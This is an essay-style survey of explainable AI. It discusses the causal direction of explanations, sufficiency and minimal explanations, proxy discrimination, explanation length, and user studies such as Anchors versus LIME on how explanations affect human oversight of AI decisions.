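The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought that the direction of an explanation depends on who is asking and why. In *The Tower and the Shadow*, a story from his book *The Scientific Image*, a guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. The host, a Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The height determines the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the Chevalier had killed a maid he loved. She says he vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, so he had to build the tower high enough to do that.

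In the housemaid's version, the shadow seems to explain the tower. Van Fraassen concluded that explanation is a "three-term relation between theory, fact, and context".

Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the Chevalier's *wish* for a long shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. The wish came before the tower, so the cause still precedes its effect. They also objected that van Fraassen sets no limits on what may count as relevant, so the planets' positions could "explain" the time of someone's death. He could answer that current science rules out astrology, but then he would be relying on science for most of what a theory of explanation should provide.

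The reply about the wish seems right, and it also applies to AI. Someone might say that an admissions system gives weight to exam results "because fewer students drop out that way". The lower drop-out rate comes after the system, so it cannot have caused the design, though the university's hope for it could have. Van Fraassen's point about context still holds in a weaker form. An officer has to choose whether to ask what the designers wanted or what produced this output, but after that choice the direction of the answer no longer depends on interest or taste.

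### What an intervention shows

James Woodward's interventionist account gives a practical way to find the direction of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or at least its probability. Any effect the intervention has on the second must come only through the first. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 8 metres, but stretching the shadow to 12 metres by holding an umbrella just beyond its tip leaves the pole 10 metres tall.

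In Woodward's account, an explanation still derives the outcome from a generalization and the facts of the case. The generalization must also remain true under at least some interventions and show how the outcome would have differed if the facts had been different. It doesn't have to be a law of nature. Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, explains the force well enough until the spring breaks. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) adopts a similar principle from earlier work in logic, that "causal explanations are deductions that respect the causal order".

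By Woodward's standard, the explanation {G, E} of Lisa's admission is incomplete. It rests on the rule that the system admits everyone with good grades and an exam pass, and that rule doesn't show what would have happened to her without the pass. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and Garcez (2021) make a similar complaint about explanations that only give an example of a change that would have reversed the decision. A bank refuses Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. He can't tell whether a smaller raise could help, for example whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. White and Garcez want such examples to come with an equation that approximates the system's behaviour near the case, though they concede that the equation may be too complicated for a bank customer.

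### A loan and a safety deposit box

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, uses another loan to show how an explanation can be sufficient and still be useless as advice. The bank grants the loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

An applicant's savings depend on their income and on the deposit they started with:

savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit

People with savings above 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box at the bank.

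Everyone with a box therefore gets the loan, because five times their savings is more than 5,000,000. If we consider only applicants who fit this description, the single premise "has a safety deposit box" is enough to guarantee the verdict. But the savings cause both the box and the loan. If a refused applicant rents a box because of this explanation, their savings stay the same and the bank refuses them again. By contrast, savings of 45,001 secure the loan at any income, since five times that amount is 225,005.

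Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency by what may happen to everything the explanation leaves out:

- Premises are weakly sufficient if setting them guarantees the verdict as long as nobody interferes with anything else.
- They are directly sufficient if setting them guarantees the verdict whatever values anyone gives to the other variables.
- They are strongly sufficient if setting them guarantees the verdict as long as nobody interferes with certain named variables, whatever happens to the rest. The premises must themselves determine the values of the named variables.

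A minimal sufficient explanation over freely varying features offers the direct kind. The difference matters to an applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000. Their savings are 15,000 + 25,000 = 40,000, which gives a total of 250,000, well above the approval threshold. Suppose the bank tells them in advance that their income and initial deposit are enough. They conclude that they don't need such high savings and spend 20,000, when they could safely have spent only a little under 5,000. Their total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan.

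| Premises | Weakly sufficient | Strongly sufficient | Directly sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50,000 and initial deposit 25,000 | Yes | Yes, if nobody interferes with the savings | No |
| Income 50,000 and savings 40,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety deposit box | No | No | No |

Beckers prefers to keep the explanation in terms of income and deposit and add the missing condition, rather than have banks give only directly sufficient explanations. The bank would then say, "This is enough, provided you leave your savings alone."

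The same link between features changes the advice for applicants the bank refuses. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000. If their savings stayed the same, they would need an income just over 100,000. But a higher income also raises their savings, so just over 85,000 is enough, again provided they don't spend the difference. An explanation that treats the two features as independent would overstate the raise they need, giving about 25,000 instead of about 10,000.

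An explanation can get the causal order right and still be odd. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire in an office, the fire sets off the sprinklers, and they put it out. As long as nobody tampers with the sprinklers, the fire is strongly sufficient for the building's survival. Beckers doesn't count the fire as a cause of the survival, because the absence of a fire would have guaranteed the same outcome without relying on the sprinklers.

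These definitions assume perfect knowledge of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. Few banks have that, and Beckers leaves cases where this knowledge is uncertain to later work.

### When the direction takes care of itself

Beckers also proved that the three kinds of sufficiency coincide when no feature influences another. Leaving the other features alone then doesn't restrict them, so it is the same as letting them take any value. Many methods for advising applicants assume this independence, but Beckers points out that it rarely holds.

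The direction of causation is also clear if the overseer only wants to know why the model gave this output, because the software computes the output from the inputs. As long as the features can vary freely, a minimal explanation includes only features that the model uses. But it can leave out others that the model uses, as {G, E} leaves out the home town, which also matters to the admissions system. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that minimality picks out the inputs on which the model relies.

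A premise can be a cause of the system's output and still be a symptom of the condition the output describes. Suppose a system diagnoses flu from fever and cough. Fever and cough explain the diagnosis, because the system computed it from them, but they don't explain the flu, which caused them. Taking paracetamol may lower a patient's fever and change the diagnosis, but the patient will still have the flu.

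Readers easily confuse causes with symptoms. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read, for each factor, that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had had it.

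People who read the explanations recommended acting on the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did. The prediction alone made no significant difference to the advice. Hearing the prediction made people expect the factors to go together with a high salary, but the explanations didn't significantly add to that expectation. The explanations instead changed people's beliefs about causes. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect.

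A smaller study, *Explanation Navigator* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Several participants saw how much each feature had contributed to a prediction about an applicant, and took a negative contribution as a sign of which way to change that feature. The scores don't support this inference. Neither this study nor the larger one used minimal sufficient explanations, but readers would probably be no more careful with "the system predicts a high salary because Tom rents a penthouse", which sounds even more like a causal claim. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns more generally that explanations based on association may give users a false sense of causal insight.

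### Leaving out impossible cases

Free variation can lengthen an explanation by including impossible applicants, such as an 18-year-old with twenty years of work experience. In *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2022) avoid this by specifying which combinations are impossible. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "drug A and not drug B" can shrink to "drug A". They proved that for every explanation that ignores the constraints, there is one that uses them and is at least as short and at least as general.

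They tested this on a decision tree that predicts recovery after a head injury. For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions, and the minimal explanation without constraints has four: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and two clinical findings. Since every patient belongs to exactly one age group, the software can replace the first two conditions with "in age group 1", which leaves three. With constraints, the share of possible patients whose shortest explanation needed five premises fell from 44% to 7%, excluding the many with very short explanations.

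The tree never tests whether a patient is in age group 1. That premise is in the explanation because it entails the two answers the tree does use. This is harmless here, since all three conditions are about age, but the safety deposit box is included for the same reason.

Gorji and Rubin's other case study is a more extreme example. A classifier determines from a tic-tac-toe board whether X has won. On one board, X has filled the top row and O has both bottom corners. When the software takes the rules of the game into account, one explanation of the verdict is that three particular squares are empty and there is an O in the bottom right corner. On a finished board, this does imply that X won. Every line through that corner contains an empty square, O has too few other marks to make a line, and a draw would have filled the board. But the explanation doesn't mention any of the Xs. It lets a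 reader infer the winner from other features of the finished board, much as one infers the pole from its shadow.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) try to solve this problem in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. Their simplest example applies to a lender that approves everyone without unpaid debts. Someone who has never borrowed can't have unpaid debts, so "has never borrowed" guarantees approval, even though the lender's system doesn't use that fact. Such explanations can far outnumber the real one. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 yes-or-no features, and that feature is present exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. For a case with all 21 features, any ten of those 20 form a minimal sufficient explanation. That makes 184,756 explanations that omit the only feature the classifier uses, and one that names it.

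Their remedy is to compare coverage, the set of possible cases to which an explanation applies. If one explanation covers all the cases another covers and more, they discard the narrower one. "No unpaid debts" also covers people who borrowed and repaid, so they discard "has never borrowed". In the example with 21 features, only the correct explanation survives. The test also favours the tree's own conditions for the head-injury patient, because many patients outside age groups 6 and 7 are not in group 1.

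However, coverage measures generality, and a symptom can be more general than a cause. Suppose an applicant to Beckers's bank has savings of exactly 1,200,000. If every premise has to use an exact value, "savings of 1,200,000" covers only people with that sum, all of whom have a safety deposit box. "Has a safety deposit box" covers them and everyone else with more than a million, so the test would discard the savings and keep the box. Allowing premises to use ranges would avoid this, because "savings above 45,000" covers far more people than the box does.

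The test doesn't help when two explanations cover exactly the same cases. Cooper and Amgoud then keep one of them, and their definition allows either. If the sun always stood at 45 degrees, "the pole is 10 metres tall" and "the shadow is 10 metres long" would be true in the same cases, and software could report whichever it found first. Checking coverage is also harder than checking sufficiency in the worst case, so the method can be slower and still not fully solve the problem.

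### Stand-ins for protected features

Constraints also weaken Darwiche and Hirth's tests for bias, because changing only the protected features may produce an applicant who could not exist. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) proved that whenever another feature can reveal the protected one, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition.

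For example, suppose a loan form records sex and title, and every man and no woman uses "Mr". One model approves all men and nobody else, and another approves everyone called "Mr" and nobody else. If the software considers only real applicants, "sex: male" and "title: Mr" are both minimal sufficient explanations of every approval, whichever model the bank uses. An auditor can tell the models apart by submitting an impossible application from a woman called "Mr", which only the second model would approve. The difference hardly matters to the women who actually apply, because both models refuse them.

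Sonna and Grastien therefore also count an explanation as biased if all the real people it covers have the same value of the protected feature. In their example from a German credit dataset, a model rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation consists of five facts, including that he is single and wants credit for a car. It doesn't mention his sex, but the dataset contains no single women who want credit for a car, so the explanation covers only men.

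This catches disguises that the original definition misses, but it depends heavily on where the constraints come from. Single women do buy cars, so the rule behind Yahya's case describes only the dataset. An explanation with enough premises may cover only a handful of people in the records, who may all be men by chance. An auditor who gets such a result should look for more cases before concluding that the bank discriminates.

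### Which system to intervene on

An overseer can check the direction of an explanation by asking whether intervening on the premise would change the verdict, and whether that intervention is on the model's input or on the world. Editing a field on the application form changes the model's input. Renting a box, earning more or curing a fever changes the world, and may change several fields at once. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts questions to AI systems in a similar way. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about causes in the world, while a question about feature weights is about the model. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about an individual decision, and a good answer usually has to draw on both the world and the model, because the applicant acts in the world and the model receives only the form.

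White and Garcez give an example in which the two interventions have different effects. For one person in a standard income dataset, a neural network gave a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. When they changed the person's entry to "married", the probability rose to 57%. Marital status is therefore a cause of the network's output, but this doesn't show that getting married would double the person's chance of earning that much.

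The safety deposit box could become a cause in the same limited sense. Beckers notes that a model trained on past applicants might learn that people with boxes always get loans. If the bank then let that model decide, renting a box would get applicants a loan without making them any more able to repay it. Applicants who found out would rent boxes, and having a box would soon stop being evidence of large savings.

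How much it matters whether a premise is a cause or a symptom depends on the overseer's task. An officer deciding whether to accept a verdict can use a symptom as evidence, as long as nobody has a reason to fake it. Someone advising a refused applicant needs premises that the applicant can change in real life, and changing them must have the promised effect. An auditor looking for the features that a model uses should edit its inputs freely, even into combinations that could not occur in reality.

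An auditor who watches only the final verdict can still miss a cause. In a hiring example by Beckers, Billy rejects every religious applicant and Cindy rejects every non-religious one. The company therefore hires nobody, and changing an applicant's religion changes only who rejects them. The auditor would have to record Billy's and Cindy's decisions separately to discover that religion caused every rejection.

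## How short the explanation should be

An explanation can include only relevant causes and still be too long to use or too terse to follow. The deletion algorithm shortens only the list of premises, so a "minimal" explanation may not be brief. Readers may care more about how much reasoning they still have to do, or how long the text takes to read.

Suppose a company's file-sharing system has one rule: anyone who can read another person's files must open their own files to everyone. An auditor asks why Carol can read Dave's files. The rule and the fact that Alice can read Bob's files are a minimal sufficient explanation. Together they guarantee Carol's access, and neither does so alone. But the explanation mentions neither Carol nor Dave, so the auditor might well think the software had answered a different question. The reader has to supply four steps:

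1. Alice can read Bob's files, so everyone can read Alice's.
2. Dave can therefore read Alice's files.
3. By the same rule, everyone can read Dave's files.
4. That includes Carol.

Writing these steps out doubles the length of the explanation and removes the difficulty. However, the deletion algorithm would treat the steps as extra premises and cut the list down again. Depending on the order of deletion, it might keep only "everyone can read Dave's files", which is the smallest sufficient explanation on the list but one from which the auditor learns almost nothing.

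Lisa's case is easier because the officer can infer her admission in one step from the rule, her good grades and her exam pass. Nobody can work out from 280 pixels and millions of weights why a neural network classifies an image as a 7, so the reader has to trust the software that checked the guarantee.

### Proofs with small steps and large ones

Researchers who work on description logics, which are formal languages for defining categories and how they relate, have long dealt with this problem. Their software often explains a conclusion by giving a "justification", a minimal set of statements that entails it. A justification is therefore a minimal sufficient explanation whose premises are statements. In *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020), Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues point out that users may find it hard to see why a conclusion follows from its justification.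 They prefer to show a proof with intermediate steps, and look for the smallest one.

Minimising the size of a proof can bring back the original difficulty. A single step from the justification to the conclusion is logically sound, so it counts as a proof even though it has no intermediate statements. The smallest proof therefore depends on which steps the software may use. Alrabbaa and colleagues leave that choice to the program that supplies the steps, and note that the single step is sometimes the most effective explanation.

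A longer proof doesn't always have easier steps, either. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, a later paper by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), compared condensed and detailed proofs of conclusions from biomedical databases. The detailed proofs were 90% longer on average, but their average step was only 10% less complex. Their most complex step was 29% more complex than in the condensed proofs, which suggested to the researchers that condensed proofs can hide difficult inferences.

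They also interviewed ten people who often work with description logics. In one task, seven of the ten found the steps of an ordinary proof easier than those of a proof that software had optimised for size. The ten disagreed about whether a large proof with simple steps is generally easier to understand than a small one with intricate steps. Some said it is, some said it is only up to a certain ratio of length to difficulty, and some said it is not, because a short proof gives a better overview. When one proof was both shorter and simpler, all ten preferred it. These are the opinions of a few experts, and an admissions officer with no training in logic would probably need smaller steps.

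### What extra length costs

The most detailed experiments on the length of explanations date from 2018 and 2019, before today's language models, and used rules that the researchers wrote by hand. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 70 to 88 people in each who did well enough on practice questions. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien, along with some observations and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation fitted the rules. The researchers chose aliens to stop people from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine.

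The following year, the same group recruited 900 people for a larger version with two more tasks (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*). In one, participants predicted a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation was right. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how many seconds each change to the explanation added to the time taken to answer correctly.

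| Change to the explanation | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming new concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a term | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A new concept might be "windy", defined for one alien as "coughing or checking the news". The researchers had expected such names to save time, but participants were consistently faster when the rules repeated the whole phrase. This slowdown from new concepts replicated well in the second study. Extra lines slowed participants less there, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating terms had no significant effect.

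Accuracy changed much less than speed. In 2018, longer explanations of the medicine recommendations led to slightly more errors, while those with more new concepts led to slightly fewer. In 2019, no change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. The practice questions also screened out many who might have struggled. In 2019, only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis, though many of the others had been rushing to get paid.

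The type of question mattered more. In 2019, participants made significantly more mistakes when they worked out the effect of a changed observation than when they predicted a recommendation. Overseers often face the first kind of question, for example when they discover that an exam result was wrong.

These results give some support for cutting irrelevant lines, since participants had to scan them to find the rule they needed. They don't show that readers benefit from cutting a premise that helps explain the verdict. They also count against shortening an explanation by inventing terms. Replacing thousands of pixels with "harbour" helps because everyone knows what a harbour is, but "texture pattern 14" wouldn't help.

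### Seven items

Both papers cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory as a reason to limit the size of explanations. That limit would allow an explanation with four features but not one with 280 pixels. The pixels are too many to read one by one, but Miller's limit is a poor guide to how many premises an explanation should have.

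One problem is that an item can be almost any size. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who doesn't recognise them, but three to someone who sees CIA, FBI and NSA. Likewise, a doctor may remember a group of symptoms as one familiar condition, while a patient has to remember each symptom. Grouping helps only when the reader already knows the groups, which may be why newly defined concepts slowed the participants down.

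Miller's limit also concerns what people hold in mind, whereas a written explanation stays on the screen. In the 2018 experiments, people coped with ten lines of rules with little loss of accuracy, though they didn't need every line. Readers do have to keep in mind any intermediate conclusions that nobody has written down. The explanation of Carol's access is hard to follow because it leaves those conclusions out, even though it has only two premises. Narayanan and colleagues say that researchers need experiments to find out how long an explanation should be, and they don't treat seven as a rule either.

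### Simple causes and sufficient causes

Psychologists have found evidence both for and against a preference for simplicity. In experiments published in 2007, Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that are both highly probable and simple, meaning that they involve fewer causes. For example, people tend to prefer explaining two symptoms with one disease rather than a separate disease for each, unless the evidence for two diseases is strong.

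Zemla and colleagues got a different result in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017) using real explanations from websites such as Reddit. People preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms, and simplicity did not predict which ones they rated highly. The researchers suggested that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

The two findings are compatible. If two explanations account for an outcome equally well, people may prefer the one with fewer causes. But everyday explanations of complicated events rarely make the outcome seem inevitable, so adding a cause can improve them. A minimal sufficient explanation appears to satisfy both preferences, because it guarantees the verdict and contains nothing superfluous. However, the guarantee holds even when the reader can't see why, and a verdict that takes four unstated steps to derive may not seem inevitable.

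People also care about which premises they get, even when the number is the same. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations that all used five features. For predictions of whether someone smokes, one version used the most informative features, including blood creatinine. The other used the informative features that people found easiest to understand, such as age and weight. When 60 participants compared the explanations side by side, the estimated probability that they would say they understood the second kind better was 72% for smoking and 65% for predictions of whether customers would leave a phone company.

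A separate group of 59 rated the explanations individually, and those ratings did not differ significantly. Nobody tested whether participants understood either version. The two versions came from different models, each trained only on its own five features. The models were about equally accurate, so a developer could reasonably choose the more understandable one. But an officer explaining an existing system's verdict can't replace creatinine with age.

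### When people needed more

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) tested the common advice to keep explanations simple. The researchers gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. They varied the explanations' soundness (how truthfully they described the system's reasoning) and completeness (how much of the system they described). The soundest versions showed some of the 100 decision trees that chose the songs, while the least sound showed a single tree with one feature. More complete versions added information such as the system's confidence and an overview of how it worked.

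People given the most complete and accurate explanations achieved three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, while most of those given a medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the first kind to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. Completeness seemed to matter more than accuracy, although very inaccurate explanations made people work harder and lose trust.

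A minimal sufficient explanation is perfectly sound but describes very little of the system. The closest match in this study, the group given explanations with high soundness and low completeness, did not do well. Each group had only about four people, so this result justifies running a larger experiment but little else.

A larger study six years later supports part of this result. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people who were not computer science students watched an AI system play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four targets the system would attack, then saw its choice. One group got no explanation. The others saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the system predicted, maps of the parts of the game that most affected its predictions, or both.

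Only the group that saw both maps and bars described the system's strategy significantly better than the group without explanations. But at three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both made the worst predictions and the group without explanations made the best. One participant complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor" from the maps and bars. At every decision, seeing both added more time than the sum of what each added alone. Participants who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

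This experiment did not test minimal explanations, because the bars showed every reward estimate. Juozapaitis and colleagues would select only enough advantages to outweigh the losses. Such a selection might have made individual choices easier to follow, but it could also have hidden a fault. The system greatly overestimated the penalties it would get for damaging its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. If the exaggerated penalty was about the same for two actions, it would cancel out in a comparison between them, and a minimal explanation of the choice would leave it out.

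More recent evidence shows that a full explanation can also be worse than none, at least for people's confidence in a system. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that choose actions according to their beliefs, goals and preferences. Suppose such an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann is not in her office, so her coffee is unavailable, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

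Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people given full ones, but not significantly more than people given none.

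Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. That may be right, but participants preferred the shorter version in only two scenarios. They preferred the full one in two others and had no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the shorter, contrastive one explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which is probably what many people wanted to know. The systems in the study were trustworthy, so the results don't show whether a short explanation would have raised confidence in a bad decision too.

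A contrastive explanation can be short because the question shows what the person already takes for granted. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a research review, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) use the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation to make a related point, that explaining something people already understand can wrongly suggest to them that they don't. An officer who has read the files of hundreds of Lisa's fellow applicants doesn't need to hear that grades matter, but a new officer might.

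Software can partly avoid guessing what people know by letting them choose how much to see. Alrabbaa and colleagues' tool first shows only the premises and the conclusion, and users can open the steps between them. Users can also list terms they know, and the tool then doesn't explain statements that use only those terms. For Carol's file access, an experienced auditor could stop at the rule and the fact about Alice, while a colleague could open all four steps. Anderson and colleagues also recommend explanations on demand, because people in their study often predicted the easier decisions well without help. However, an overseer who wrongly thinks a case is easy has no reason to ask for more.

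### Whether a list of weights explains anything

The most complete explanation of a neural network's output would list every weight in the network. Erasmus and colleagues would count even this list as an explanation, because the weights and the input values together entail the output.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez replies that this is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, and false if it means that someone can always give a true account of what produced it. He argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would make equivalent predictions. He also denies that a list of weights can serve as a law, because it describes one particular artefact and Hempel required laws to be general.

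Both arguments seem weak when the overseer has full access to the model. Other weights could have produced the same behaviour, but the operator can read the actual ones from a file. A trained network, like the admissions rule, also covers cases that never occurred. Páez compares models to laws of nature for this reason earlier in the chapter.

A better objection is that a reader with all the weights still couldn't connect them to the features of the case, since the effect of each input depends on the others. But this objection concerns understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues agree that complexity reduces understanding. Both sides would expect an officer to learn very little from a printout of the weights, so much of the dispute is about what the word "explanation" should mean.

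Páez would rather aim for understanding, which he thinks people show by using a system successfully. Someone who understands a system can correctly say what would have happened if things had been different, or can repair, improve or exploit it. Success has no single measure, because people use systems for different purposes. The philosopher Will Fleisher also treats understanding as the fundamental idea.

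Páez allows simplified explanations that are only "true enough", while Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to be accurate. "The system admits people with good grades" would be enough for an admissions officer who wants a rough idea of who will get in, but not for an auditor looking for discrimination, because it leaves out the one exception to that rule.

If we judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict other cases, a minimal one can be too short, even when a longer one is easy to read. With four yes-or-no features, there are 16 possible kinds of applicant. "Good grades and an exam pass" lets the officer predict the verdict for four of them. Lisa's complete reason, "good grades, and either an exam pass or a rich home town", covers six. Adding "or being male" gives the system's whole rule, which determines the verdict for all 16.

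## Testing whether the explanation improves oversight

An explanation such as "good grades and an exam pass" helps with other cases only if the officer reads it correctly, remembers it and applies it only where it holds. Officers may fail at any of these. They may also sign just because there is an explanation, and so catch fewer mistakes than they did without one. Only experiments with people can show which of these happens, and the answer depends heavily on what the experimenter measures.

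### What to measure

Users' opinions of an explanation are the easiest evidence to collect. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and measured everything by self-report, including how far they relied on the AI. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had laypeople rate six kinds of explanation and found that preferences varied with the person and the situation. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies and noted that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. Of these three, only performance shows whether people made better decisions.

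People are poor judges of which explanations help them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and then predict what the AI would do with an altered input. For film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no relationship. On income data, a combination of several explanations got the second-highest ratings but improved predictions by only 0.3 points. Conversely, in a loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), people found explanations of what would change the verdict harder to understand but made more accurate decisions with them.

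Four other measures come closer to what an overseer does:

- Simulatability is how well a person can predict the system's output. In a forward test the inputs are new, and in a counterfactual test they are altered versions of a case the person has already seen.
- Appropriate reliance counts both the right verdicts that the person accepts and the wrong ones that the person overrides.
- Error detection is the share of wrong verdicts that the person overrides.
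- Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

These can move in different directions. In an invented example, an AI recommends admission or refusal for 100 applicants and is correct on 80. Officers working without it would be correct on 70.

| Invented counts | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 74 |
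| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 9 | 14 |
| Total accepted (of 100) | 73 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 20) | 11 | 6 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 75 | 80 |

Reporting only that the explanation raised both accuracy and agreement with the AI would be truthful, but it would omit that the officers caught barely half as many errors as before. Their 80 correct decisions are also no more than the university would get by approving every recommendation unread. Accuracy rose only because the officers deferred to the AI more. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong recommendations separately, and compare the officers' accuracy with that of the AI working alone.

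Grading reliance by outcomes also has a drawback, because it can give identical decisions different grades. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so relying on the advice counts as "appropriate" in one case and "inappropriate" in the other. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. That is fairer to an individual loan officer, but experimenters then have to estimate how accurate the person and the AI each are. Over many cases, the number of errors caught is still worth knowing.

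### The anchors experiment

The most direct evidence on sufficient explanations comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced a tool of the same name. An anchor is a short rule such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". The software starts with an empty rule and adds conditions until it can estimate with high confidence that the model makes the same prediction for at least 95% of inputs that fit the rule. Among the rules that meet this threshold, it selects the one that applies to the most cases.

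The user study had 26participants, all students with some training in machine learning. They looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then at one prediction with an explanation, then at a second. Before and after each step, they predicted what the model would do with ten new cases. They were told to predict only when very confident, and they could answer "I don't know". The explanations were either anchors or lists of feature scores from LIME. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again.

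The published figures show how often participants answered and how often those answers were right. The last column is the product of the two, which is roughly the share of all cases that participants predicted correctly.

| | Answered | Right when they answered | Right out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no explanation | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Income, one LIME explanation | 89% | 68% | 61% |
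| Income, one anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% |
| Income, two LIME explanations | 79% | 90% | 71% |
| Income, two anchors | 62% | 87% | 54% |
| Rearrest, no explanation | 64% | 83% | 53% |
| Rearrest, one LIME explanation | 55% | 98% | 54% |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% |
| Rearrest, two LIME explanations | 63% | 73% | 46% |
| Rearrest, two anchors | 45% | 96% | 43% |

Ribeiro and colleagues rightly emphasise the middle column. People who had seen an anchor were almost always right when they made a prediction, and they mostly knew when the rule didn't apply. They were also fast, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income data after one anchor, compared with about 29 after one LIME explanation. In a third task, participants predicted a model's answers to questions about a photograph. For one image, 62% of the predictions they chose to make were correct without explanations, compared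 with 58% with LIME and 93% with an anchor.

The last column, however, shows that one anchor did not increase the number of income cases people predicted correctly, and it halved the number for rearrests, because people declined to answer so often. Whether that matters depends on the overseer. Knowing which cases are doubtful helps an officer a lot if they can send those cases to a colleague, but much less if they have to decide every case.

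Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. Two thought they would be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Two years later, Hase and Bansal tested anchors, LIME and three other kinds of explanation under stricter conditions. Thirty-two undergraduates gave more than 2,100 answers about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted income from the dataset Ribeiro and colleagues had used.

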